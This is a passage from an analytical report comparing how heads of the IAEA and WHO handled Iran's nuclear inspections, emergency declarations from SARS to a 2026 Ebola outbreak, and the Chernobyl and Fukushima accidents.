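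Grossi did not choose the dates, damning as they look. The Board had set the deadline for his report, and Netanyahu said after the first strikes that he had ordered preparations for them in November 2024. Grossi also gave little support to the claim that Iran was racing for a bomb. He reported no credible indications of a structured weapons programme still under way, and he told the Board on 9 June that diplomacy was the only way forward (IAEA, 2025). He was deeply worried about Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, but so were most of the governments that opposed the war. Nothing suggests that a milder report would have stopped the attack, though the resolution made the attack easier to defend.

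Iran has a better case about Grossi's response to the bombing. On 13 June he told the Board that nuclear facilities "must never be attacked", whatever the circumstances. He recalled General Conference resolutions under which an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. His reports named both attackers, but he did not condemn the attacks in his own name, whereas in 2023, when Iran barred some of his inspectors, he had written "I strongly condemn". He had practical reasons for restraint, since he needed cooperation from all sides. He would also soon seek the post of UN Secretary-General, for which he needed American consent, but there is no evidence that this affected his wording.

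### How the Board voted

The table lists the main decisions on Iran. The figures from 2024 on appear in The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

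| Date | Director General | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | ElBaradei | Deplores breaches | No vote | | |
| September 2005 | ElBaradei | Finds non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | ElBaradei | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| November 2011 | Amano | Expresses concern over possible weapons work | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| December 2015 | Amano | Closes the weapons file | No vote | | |
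| June 2020 | Grossi | Calls for access to two sites | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| June 2022 | Grossi | Calls for answers on uranium particles | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| June 2024 | Grossi | Censures lack of cooperation | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| June 2025 | Grossi | Finds non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| June 2026 | Grossi | Demands an account of uranium stocks | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Grossi | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

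Under Grossi alone, support for resolutions on Iran fell from thirty votes to nineteen and then recovered to twenty-three. His report of May 2025 contained the most detailed findings against Iran in a decade, yet the resolution based on it received one vote fewer than a milder resolution the year before. This is partly because a finding of non-compliance is a harsher step and partly because the Board's membership changes every year. But if a Director General's evidence or wording decided these votes, support should have risen in 2025.

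The biggest change was in the positions of Russia and China, which abstained in 2005, voted with the West in 2006 and 2011, and have opposed the resolutions since 2020. The Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran in the four years after the first referral, and four of them imposed sanctions. After the second referral, The Philadelphia Inquirer judged sanctions unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

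### Refusing inspectors

A state under safeguards can refuse inspectors the agency proposes. Under Article 9 of its agreement, Iran can object to any inspector, either at once or after the inspector has started work, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board, but the Board cannot put a particular inspector back to work in Iran.

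Iran has barred International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors under all three directors general. It barred 38 in January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions, and two more in 2010 over a report it called false. In September 2023 it withdrew its approval of about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, according to Arab News' *Iran informs IAEA of decision to withdraw designation of several experienced inspectors*. TRENDS MENA reported that Iran called this retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. The withdrawal did not directly affect those governments, since inspectors work for the agency.

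The effect of barring inspectors on the agency's knowledge is difficult to measure. The European Union spoke of a "direct and severe impact" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Urges Iran to Immediately Reconsider Barring of IAEA Inspectors*). Iran replied in its 2025 note that 125 inspectors still worked in the agency's Iran office and that in 2024 Iran received 493 of the 682 inspections in countries without an Additional Protocol in force. These figures show how much work the agency did but not how skilled the inspectors were. According to Grossi, the barred inspectors knew enrichment technology especially well. In January 2023, inspectors at Fordow noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency, which a less experienced team could have missed.

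When Iran ended its extra cooperation with the IAEA in February 2021, it shut inspectors out of the workshops that make and test centrifuges, and the agency no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has. Inspectors continued their routine count of declared uranium. When the bombing began in June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

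In August 2025 Iran objected to two more inspectors, who had taken pages describing the interior of Fordow back to Vienna after an inspection. The agency called this an oversight, said it had returned the pages within two weeks, and considered Iran's objection unjustified.

### Access since the attacks

The agency pulled all its inspectors out of Iran by the end of June 2025 because of the danger. On 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances and kept negotiating. In Cairo on 9 September he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. Grossi told the Board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025).

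Britain, France and Germany restored the UN's old sanctions in late September, and on 20 November the Board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium. Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day. For the second November in a row, a deal Grossi had negotiated with Tehran collapsed after a Western resolution. The Western governments had reason to act, since Iran had still not delivered the report on the bombed sites that it promised in Cairo. But the sequence is hard to reconcile with the view that Grossi simply does what they want.

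In February 2026 the agency saw vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked for access. Iran refused, citing the earlier attacks. Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February as a technical adviser. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and verification stopped a second time.

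Inspectors returned in June, but only to the Bushehr power station. That month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The inspections did not go ahead, and by September the two sides were exchanging strikes again. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council over the old uranium particles, fifteen months after finding it in non-compliance. Grossi told the Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

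Iran says talks on inspections cannot proceed while the American president threatens its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its ambassador told the Board in November that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The four Western powers answered that inspectors had long been ready and that no technical obstacle remained (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran is right that the bombing ended the inspections, which had continued until the day the attacks began. But the agreement has no exception for war, and Iran has admitted inspectors to Bushehr, so it can protect them when it chooses to.

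Under its own standards, the agency should check highly enriched uranium every month, but it has not checked Iran's since June 2025. It has lost what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets them recognize material they have counted before. If inspectors return, they will have to reconstruct that record from Iran's account and what they can still measure.

One declared plant has never had an inspection. Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the bombing, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

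## Declaring health emergencies at the WHO

Unlike the IAEA, the WHO has no inspectors who can demand entry to a country, so a Director-General deciding whether to declare an international emergency depends on governments for most of the facts. Since 2003 three Directors-General have had to judge when to raise the alarm: Gro Harlem Brundtland, Margaret Chan and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus. Brundtland acted before the formal power to declare an emergency existed.

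### What the Regulations require

The International Health Regulations took their present form in 2005. The amended text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), requires a government to assess unusual health events on its territory using a chart in an annex. The government must decide whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza always requires notification. The 24 hours start with the assessment, not the first patient, so a government that is slow to investigate may still meet the deadline.

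The WHO can also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries. It must ask the government concerned to confirm them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government turns down the WHO's offer to help assess the risk and the danger is great enough, the amended rules say the WHO "should" tell other governments what it knows, whereas the earlier text said "may".

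An event qualifies as an international emergency if it is extraordinary, threatens other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths. The Director-General must consider the affected state's reports, the decision chart in the International Health Regulations, the science, the Emergency Committee's advice, and the risks to health and to international traffic. The Director-General also convenes the committee and gives it an agenda and any draft recommendations. The affected state may present its views to the committee but cannot ask it to postpone the meeting.

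A declaration obliges the Director-General to issue non-binding temporary recommendations on matters such as screening, treatment and travel. It also allows the WHO to share with other governments information that it would otherwise have to withhold. It does not release a fixed sum of money. Much of its effect comes from how others respond, for example by funding research or closing borders. *Day Zero* (2026), a statement by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), treats a declaration as the start of the 100 days in which the "100 Days Mission" aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready.

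The 2024 amendments came into force on 19 September 2025 and apply to 182 of the 196 states bound by the Regulations, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The United States rejected them. The amendments introduced the "pandemic emergency", which requires a communicable disease that meets all four of these conditions: wide spread within several states, health systems there unable to cope, substantial social or economic disruption, and a need for enhanced international action. For the first three, a high risk is enough. The amendments also oblige the Director-General to assess and publish which medical products the response needs and whether countries can get them. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* explains that they also set up a mechanism to coordinate funding, which supporters of the Regulations had long wanted.

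Reviews in 2015 and 2021 recommended adding a warning level below an emergency, because a Director-General who can only declare an emergency or not has a reason to wait. Governments did not add one, but the Director-General can still issue informal warnings at any time.

### SARS, 2003

When SARS, a severe new pneumonia, emerged in southern China in late 2002, the Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They did not require China to report SARS, and they gave Brundtland no power to declare an emergency.

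On 10 February 2003, the WHO's Beijing office heard of a deadly illness in Guangdong province. China confirmed an outbreak the next day and soon said it was under control. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. On 12 March, after hospital staff in Hanoi and Hong Kong had fallen ill, the WHO issued a global alert. Three days later it named the disease SARS and published advice for travellers. On 2 April it advised people to put off non-essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and on 23 April it added Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto.

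No rule authorized this advice, and Brundtland did not ask the places she named for their consent. Canada protested that the outbreak in Toronto was already coming under control and that the WHO had not consulted it properly. Ontario's health minister flew to Geneva to object, and the WHO withdrew the advice on Toronto after six days. Brundtland said publicly that China should have let the WHO help sooner. A WHO team that had been waiting in Beijing since late March reached Guangdong on 3 April, the day after the first travel advice. On 20 April China dismissed its health minister and Beijing's mayor and admitted to many more cases in the capital.

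The pressure may have helped, but there were other causes. Hong Kong published its own figures, a Chinese military doctor had exposed the concealment in Beijing, and China's new leaders had their own reasons to change course. Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, had announced in 2002 that she would not seek a second term, so she did not need votes for re-election. She also relied on experienced staff, including David Heymann, the head of the communicable diseases programme, who had pressed for the alert.

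Governments did not punish the WHO for this. In May 2003 the Assembly asked it to keep using unofficial reports and to issue alerts when necessary. The International Health Regulations of 2005 then gave the Director-General a formal power to declare emergencies, but also required the Director-General to consult the affected state and seek a committee's advice, neither of which Brundtland had had to do.

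### Chan, influenza and Ebola

Chan had been Hong Kong's director of health during SARS, and local legislators had criticized her response as too slow. Her first test at the WHO was a new influenza virus. The United States reported two cases in California on 18 April 2009, while Mexico was investigating outbreaks of severe pneumonia. The Emergency Committee met on 25 April, and Chan declared an emergency the same day.

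Few people objected to that declaration. The charge of false alarm was about a separate scale of pandemic phases, which measured how widely a virus had spread, not how many people it killed. At the Assembly in May, Britain, Japan and others urged Chan to consider severity before she moved to the top phase. She declared the top phase on 11 June, when the WHO had counted nearly 30,000 cases in 74 countries and 144 deaths. This triggered vaccine contracts that governments had signed in advance. The pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, and governments were left with vaccine they did not need.

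In 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that experts who had helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had also done paid work for drug companies. The WHO had kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret to protect them from pressure, which made it harder to answer the charge. In 2011 a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, found no evidence of malfeasance and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on the decisions. But it criticized the secrecy, the weak handling of conflicts of interest and the lack of a severity measure. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

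The Ebola outbreak in Guinea became public on 23 March 2014, and the virus soon spread to two other poor countries, Liberia and Sierra Leone. On 31 March Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating patients, called the outbreak unprecedented, and a WHO spokesman disputed this the next day. In late June the charity said the epidemic was out of control. Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the outbreak became public, by which time there had been more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths.

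The motives for this delay are unusually well documented. Emails and memos that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that senior staff had discussed a declaration in early June 2014. A memo to Chan dated 10 June advised that one "could be seen as a hostile act" and might hamper cooperation with the affected countries. Officials also worried about those countries' economies and the pilgrimage to Mecca. An internal draft that the news agency had obtained in 2014 described the heads of the WHO's country offices in Africa as "politically motivated appointments". The regional director for Africa, whom African governments choose, made these appointments, so Chan had limited control over the people who were supposed to warn her.

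The memo records what her advisers told her but not her own view. She did not convene the committee for another eight weeks, although the Regulations allowed her to do so sooner. An independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, reported in July 2015 that there had been "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. It found that warnings from experienced staff either did not reach senior leaders or did not impress them, and that the early months had lacked independent and courageous decisions. The panel also blamed governments. Nearly a quarter of the WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not recommended, which gave affected countries a reason to fear a declaration.

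Chan moved faster on Zika. She declared an emergency over a cluster of birth defects on 1 February 2016, the day the committee first met, though this was still 82 days after Brazil had declared a national emergency. She acted on the suspicion that the Zika virus caused the defects, which scientists had not yet proved.

### Tedros and his committees

Tedros took office in 2017 and at first did what his committees advised. On 1 August 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in the east of the country, where armed groups were fighting. The committee advised against declaring an international emergency in October 2018, in April 2019 and again in June, after infected travellers had reached Uganda. Its June chair said there was nothing to gain from a declaration and much to lose, because neighbours might close their borders. Tedros declared the emergency on 17 July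 2019, after a case in the city of Goma on the Rwandan border and a fourth committee meeting. By then the outbreak had lasted 350 days and killed more than 1,600 people.

The committee's reasoning was open to criticism. Under the Regulations, the decision depends mainly on whether an event is extraordinary and could spread, and only partly on whether declaring an emergency will help. The virus had already crossed a border in June, so the committee's decision then rested on a forecast of how other governments would react.

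#### COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 the WHO picked up a public notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It asked China for information the next day and received some on 3 January. Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January, and on 20 January China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. The committee met on 22 January and split almost evenly over whether the outbreak was an emergency. Tedros asked it to meet again the next day. It was still divided, and he decided not to declare an emergency. He went to Beijing and met President Xi Jinping on 28 January. Two days later the committee met again and almost unanimously favoured an emergency, and Tedros declared one. Most of the roughly 7,800 confirmed cases were in China, and 98 were in 18 other countries.

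The declaration came 30 days after the first notice and eight days after the committee first met. In June 2020 the Associated Press published recordings of internal WHO meetings from early January. In them, Michael Ryan, the emergencies chief, feared a repeat of SARS, and Maria Van Kerkhove, a senior epidemiologist, complained of having too little information to plan properly. The head of the WHO's China office said the Chinese were sharing data with him 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. Several Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before it became public. *Der Spiegel* reported that German intelligence believed Xi had asked Tedros on 21 January to delay a warning. The WHO replied that the two had not spoken that day, and no one has published evidence for the claim.

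The main review was by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. It concluded in May 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so Tedros could have declared an emergency about a week earlier than he did. It blamed the Regulations for slowing the WHO down, and called February 2020 a lost month because most governments responded to the declaration by waiting to see what would happen. An earlier declaration probably would not have made these governments act, since they did not act on the one of 30 January. But it would have given some others an extra week to prepare, at a stage when a week mattered.

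#### Praise for China

Tedros's public praise of China did more lasting damage to his reputation than the eight-day delay in declaring an emergency. On 30 January he said that China was "setting a new standard for outbreak response" and praised its commitment to transparency, although his own staff had complained in private about how little information it was sharing.

WHO officials defended the praise as necessary for access. The Associated Press recordings partly support them, because they show that officials wanted to coax more data out of China and feared losing what they had. In Beijing, Tedros won agreement to an international mission, which worked in China from 16 to 24 February and brought back useful information on how the disease spread and how severe it was. The WHO cannot legally enter a country against its will, and the Regulations require it to work through the government. Tedros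 also declared the emergency only two days after he met Xi, which a director-general under China's control would have been less likely to do.

Still, Tedros praised China more than he needed to for access. He could have thanked it for the genome, which was useful, and said nothing about transparency. Other governments relied on the WHO to tell them how far to trust the Chinese figures, and he vouched for a record that his staff did not believe. The praise also gained little. A team studying the origins of the virus did not arrive until January 2021, and Tedros later said that it had trouble getting raw data. When he called for more openness in July 2021, China rejected his plan for further studies. Brundtland's experience in 2003 suggests that a WHO head can criticize a government publicly and still get access, though one case cannot prove that this would have worked in 2020.

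#### Mpox

In May 2022 mpox, a viral disease that had long circulated in parts of Africa, began to spread in Europe and North America, mainly among men who have sex with men. In June the committee advised against declaring an emergency. It met again on 21 July, when nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Opponents argued that the disease was rarely severe, that it was largely confined to one group, and that a declaration might increase stigma. Supporters pointed to its rapid spread in new places through a form of transmission that scientists did not yet understand well. Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July, 77 days after the WHO learned of the first British case. He was the first Director-General to do so without the committee's agreement, and he described himself as a tie-breaker.

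This is the best documented of the decisions because the report of that meeting gave the reasons on both sides. Two years later, a new strain of mpox spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to its neighbours. Burundi confirmed its first cases on 25 July 2024, and Tedros declared a second mpox emergency on 14 August with the committee's unanimous support. That emergency ended in September 2025.

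### Ebola in 2026

The latest declaration, and the first under the amended Regulations, was Tedros's quickest. On 5 May 2026 the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri province, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. According to WHO (2026), the first known patient fell ill on 24 April. A local laboratory found nothing in twenty samples because the standard Ebola test it used cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, the rare species responsible. A laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May, and Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day.

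Tedros consulted both health ministers and declared the emergency two days later, before convening a committee. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons. Eight of the first thirteen conclusive test results from Ituri were positive, which suggested an outbreak much larger than the 246 suspected cases. Two travellers with no apparent link to each other had fallen ill in Kampala, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment. He also thanked the two governments for their "frankness". He told reporters that no previous Director-General had declared an emergency before convening a committee, and that the need was urgent (WHO's transcript of 20 May). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that the outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

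The American government had left the WHO by then but still criticized its response. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the organization was "a little late" in identifying the outbreak (Jamaica Observer, *Rubio says WHO was ‘a little late’ on identifying Ebola outbreak*, 2026). A State Department official complained that the WHO had taken ten days to confirm it (News Central TV, *Rubio Slams WHO Over Late Ebola Response*). Tedros suggested that the criticism might come from a "lack of understanding" of the Regulations (LBCI, *WHO says US criticism of Ebola response*, 2026). His regional director for Africa, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, told The Intercept (2026) that member states, not the WHO, declare outbreaks.

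Janabi was right about outbreaks, though the Director-General does declare international emergencies. The complaint about the ten days is fair as a criticism of detection, but most of that time passed before anyone had a positive test. WHO officials blamed doctors' low suspicion of Ebola and referred to a "four-week detection gap", although the dates they gave are only 19 days apart. The true gap was probably longer. By 20 May the WHO thought the outbreak had begun about two months earlier, according to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu (2026).

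The quick declaration did not contain the epidemic. According to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee estimated about 5,000 cases in August, warned that the true number of infections might be three or four times higher, and said that basic control measures were still not reaching enough people. It blamed armed conflict and distrust of the authorities, but also weak coordination of the response. By 17 November there were 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and Tedros kept the emergency in force. The West African epidemic, which Chan declared an emergency after 138 days, infected about 28,000 people. The number of days a head takes to declare an emergency reflects the head's conduct but is a poor predictor of how an outbreak will end.

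### Explaining the delays

The table shows the number of days between the first clear report to the WHO, or the first official announcement, and the emergency declaration. Because the starting point varies, small differences mean little.

| Outbreak | Head | Clock starts | Alarm | Days | Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | Brundtland | 10 February 2003 | 12 March 2003 (alert) | 30 | No committee existed |
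| Influenza | Chan | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | In favour |
| Ebola, West Africa | Chan | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | In favour |
| Zika | Chan | 11 November 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 82 | In favour |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | Tedros | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | Against three times, then in favour |
| COVID-19 | Tedros | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Divided, then in favour |
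| Mpox | Tedros | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | Against, then divided |
| Mpox, new strain | Tedros | 25 July 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 20 | In favour |
| Ebola, Bundibugyo | Tedros | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | In favour, after the declaration |

The delays varied too much under the same head to be explained by temperament. Chan took seven days in one case and 138 in another, and Tedros ranged from 12 to 350. Brundtland, whom commentators remember as the bold one, took exactly as long to issue her first global alert as Tedros took to declare COVID-19 an emergency. She stood out because she then named places to avoid and criticized China.

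A better version of the argument is that heads react to the last criticism they received. Chan acted quickly on influenza after Hong Kong's legislators called her slow over SARS. Critics then accused her of alarmism, and she was slow to act on Ebola. After the Stocking panel criticized that delay, she acted on Zika before the science was settled. Tedros deferred to a divided committee over COVID-19. After the Independent Panel's report, he overrode a committee over mpox and acted on Bundibugyo without waiting for one. The sequence fits well, but no document shows either head reasoning this way, and with so few cases the pattern could be a coincidence. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* also notes that memories of the West African epidemic still shape how people judge Ebola's risk, which would have pushed any head to act quickly in 2026.

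Deference to the affected state is the explanation with the strongest documentary support, which comes from the June 2014 memo. It also fits the quick declarations, because the United States reported its influenza cases openly and the Congolese and Ugandan governments agreed to the 2026 declaration. The evidence that Tedros deferred to China in January 2020 is weaker than it looks, because he also followed a reluctant committee three times over Congo, a far less powerful country. Accepting the committee's division on 23 January was therefore his normal practice at the time, though what he said about China went well beyond it. He broke with the committee in 2022 over an outbreak centred on Europe, but governments there were not resisting a declaration, so that case cannot show whether he would have overridden a committee against the wishes of a powerful state.

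There is less evidence that heads deferred to a voting bloc. African governments vote in the WHO's elections as a large group, and both long delays over Ebola concerned African countries. But in 2024 the African Union's health agency declared a continental mpox emergency the day before Tedros declared his, and in the Congo outbreak of 2018–19 the advice to wait came from independent experts. Heads who did not face re-election were not consistently bolder. Brundtland was leaving office, and Tedros had just won his final term when he overrode the committee in 2022, but Chan was also in her final term during her longest delay.

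In most outbreaks, poor information explains the early part of the delay better than the later part. China's concealment delayed the WHO by weeks in 2003 and again in January 2020, and an unsuitable test delayed it by days in 2026. Once the facts were available, the WHO took two days to declare an emergency for Bundibugyo, eight for COVID-19 and almost seven weeks for West African Ebola, counting the last from the charity's warning that the epidemic was out of control. In eastern Congo, the WHO had its own staff in place throughout the 350 days before the declaration.

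The Director-General therefore had the most influence between learning of an outbreak and declaring an emergency. In 2014 that period was long because Chan and her advisers feared offending governments, and in 2018–19 because Tedros would not go against his experts. A different Director-General could have shortened both delays under the same rules, as Tedros showed when he later acted against one committee's advice and before another had advised him.

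## Nuclear accidents and plants in war zones

When a reactor fails, the Director General of the IAEA has fewer powers than the head of the WHO in an epidemic. He cannot declare an emergency, and he cannot send anyone to the plant unless the government agrees. Safeguards do not cover reactor safety, which remains each state's responsibility. Blix worked within these limits after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, as did Amano after Fukushima in 2011, and Grossi has done so since Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine in 2022.

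### Chernobyl, 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told the IAEA late on 28 April, after the radioactive cloud had reached Scandinavia and Sweden had demanded an explanation. About a week later, Blix was in Moscow with Morris Rosen, an American who ran the agency's safety work, and Leonard Konstantinov, a Soviet deputy. On 8 May they flew within half a mile of the reactor.

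The official history, Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, says Blix went "upon his own initiative and at the invitation" of the Soviet government. Moscow had good reason to invite him. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets*, Western governments were complaining of secrecy while Radio Moscow called the damage "insignificant". A visit from an agency that promoted nuclear power, with a Soviet official in the party, was a fairly safe way to answer those complaints.

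The Soviets promised Blix daily radiation readings from seven stations, an account of the causes at a meeting in Vienna that summer, and talks on an early warning system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reactor Fire Out, Atom Agency Says* (1986). But the agency would pass the readings to governments and not to the public, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Gaining Control at Chernobyl, Panel Says*. Rosen admitted that the Soviets had handed over no systematic data on radiation levels. Asked whether he was satisfied with what they had told him, Blix replied, "Emphatically, yes." His team also told reporters that the core had not melted, which an American reactor scientist immediately and correctly doubted.

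Critics held this against Blix for years. Nuclear Monitor's *Hans Blix past and future president of the IAEA* (1993) accused him of suggesting to the public that there was no cause for panic. He was certainly defending the nuclear industry as well as reporting on the accident. In June 1986 he told a nuclear conference that nuclear power was "not a luxury we can drop like a garment".

Blix's courtesy may have helped him later. At the Vienna meeting in August, Soviet experts spoke frankly about most of the reactor's design faults, though they put more blame on the operators than later studies did. In November, Blix told a British minister that Soviet cooperation had been essential to the agency's work after the accident, according to the official note, *Mr Renton's Call on Dr Hans Blix* (Henderson, 1986).

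Blix also took proposals for two treaties straight to the Board. Government experts drafted them in July and August, and the General Conference adopted both in September, five months after the explosion. Fischer calls this a speed record for agreements between governments.

- The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to warn others, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident could send dangerous amounts of radiation across a border.
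- The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets out how a state can ask for help and how the agency coordinates it. The state decides whether to ask.

In *The post-Chernobyl outlook for nuclear power*, Blix (1986) argued that the first treaty would probably have brought the Soviet Union's neighbours an earlier warning. In the same speech he said that governments were unlikely to accept mandatory safety inspections, and he did not press for them. He hoped instead that more governments would invite the agency's review teams, and they did. By the end of 1995 the agency had sent 79 teams to study how plants were run, and only three member states with working power reactors had never received one.

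### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Fuel melted in three reactors, and about 80,000 people had to leave their homes. According to the agency's own record (IAEA 2011), its staff activated the emergency system within an hour of the earthquake and offered Japan help an hour later. Amano was in Tokyo on 17 March, six days after the accident, which was sooner than Blix had travelled.

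The public saw a much slower IAEA. It held no press conference until 14 March, and its experts took a week to start work on the ground. Brumfiel's *Nuclear Agency Faces Reform Calls* described briefings full of temperature and pressure readings with little context. When radioactive iodine turned up in Tokyo's tap water, the WHO said plainly that it posed no immediate risk to adults, while the IAEA repeated what Japanese officials had announced. Olli Heinonen, by then at Harvard, said the agency should give its own assessment and seek information it lacked.

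Amano defended himself before the Board on 21 March. He said that the IAEA was not a "nuclear safety watchdog" and that its emergency arrangements reflected "the realities of the 1980s" (UN News, *Nuclear emergency response must be upgraded in light of Japanese crisis*, 2011).

The record supports Amano in part. Findlay (2012), in *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog*, reports that Japan chose not to invoke the assistance convention and dealt directly with a few governments instead. Some of what it first told the agency was grossly inaccurate. American regulators also complained privately that they knew very little. Board members, including the United States, China and India, had earlier blocked a plan for routine cooperation with the organization that monitors nuclear tests, which works in the same building and has radiation detectors around the world. So Amano had to ask for its data on 16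 March, and he received it two days later.

But nothing barred the agency from publishing its own analysis. Findlay notes that the notification convention does not address whether the agency may circulate information from other sources, and that the agency's emergency plan gave it several roles besides passing on messages. The agency could have explained on the first day how this type of reactor works and what happens when one loses its cooling, without asking Japan for information.

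The agency did once publish an awkward finding of its own. On 30 March it announced that soil from Iitate, a village about 40 kilometres from the plant and mostly outside the evacuation zone, had exceeded one of its criteria for evacuation. Because the finding rested on a single sample, it confused residents and officials, as Tamakawa (2011) described in *IAEA becomes minor player in nuclear crisis*. The warning was sound, and in April Japan told the whole village to leave.

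Some critics blamed Amano's nationality. Borger (2011), in *UN's nuclear watchdog IAEA under fire over response to Japanese disaster*, noted that he had won the post after Tokyo lobbied energetically for him. The agency cleared its information with the Japanese authorities, which gave an impression of "kowtowing", in Findlay's word. But Blix, a Swede, had been at least as indulgent towards the Soviet Union, and Amano did press Japanese ministers for better information. Heads of the agency seem to defer to the country where an accident happens, whatever their nationality.

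After criticism from China and South Korea, Japan soon changed its mind about the IAEA and began to seek the agency's endorsement for almost everything it did, although Amano had no more power than he had in March. In late May, Japan received an eighteen-member IAEA mission led by Britain's chief nuclear inspector. The mission found that Japan had underestimated the danger from tsunamis but called the response of the plant's workers "exemplary".

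#### The safety plan

In June 2011 Amano proposed that the agency systematically review the safety of all nuclear power plants. Ministers asked for an action plan, which grew weaker in successive drafts over the summer, according to a comparison in Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011). The agency first dropped a target of reviewing a tenth of the world's roughly 440 reactors within three years and the idea of picking them at random. The next draft said that governments would "commit to periodically invite" reviews. By the end of August governments were only "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them.

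The Board adopted the plan by consensus on 13 September. The United States, India, China and Pakistan had resisted compulsory inspections, Dahl reported for Reuters, while Germany, France, Switzerland and others wanted the plan to go further. Diplomats blamed American pressure above all, according to Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved*. Canada called the plan "timid" and said it fell short of Amano's own recommendations (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011)). Amano told the Board that the plan was a significant step forward, although his staff had already deleted that claim from the text. He did win one useful change, an instruction that the secretariat provide analysis and possible scenarios in future emergencies.

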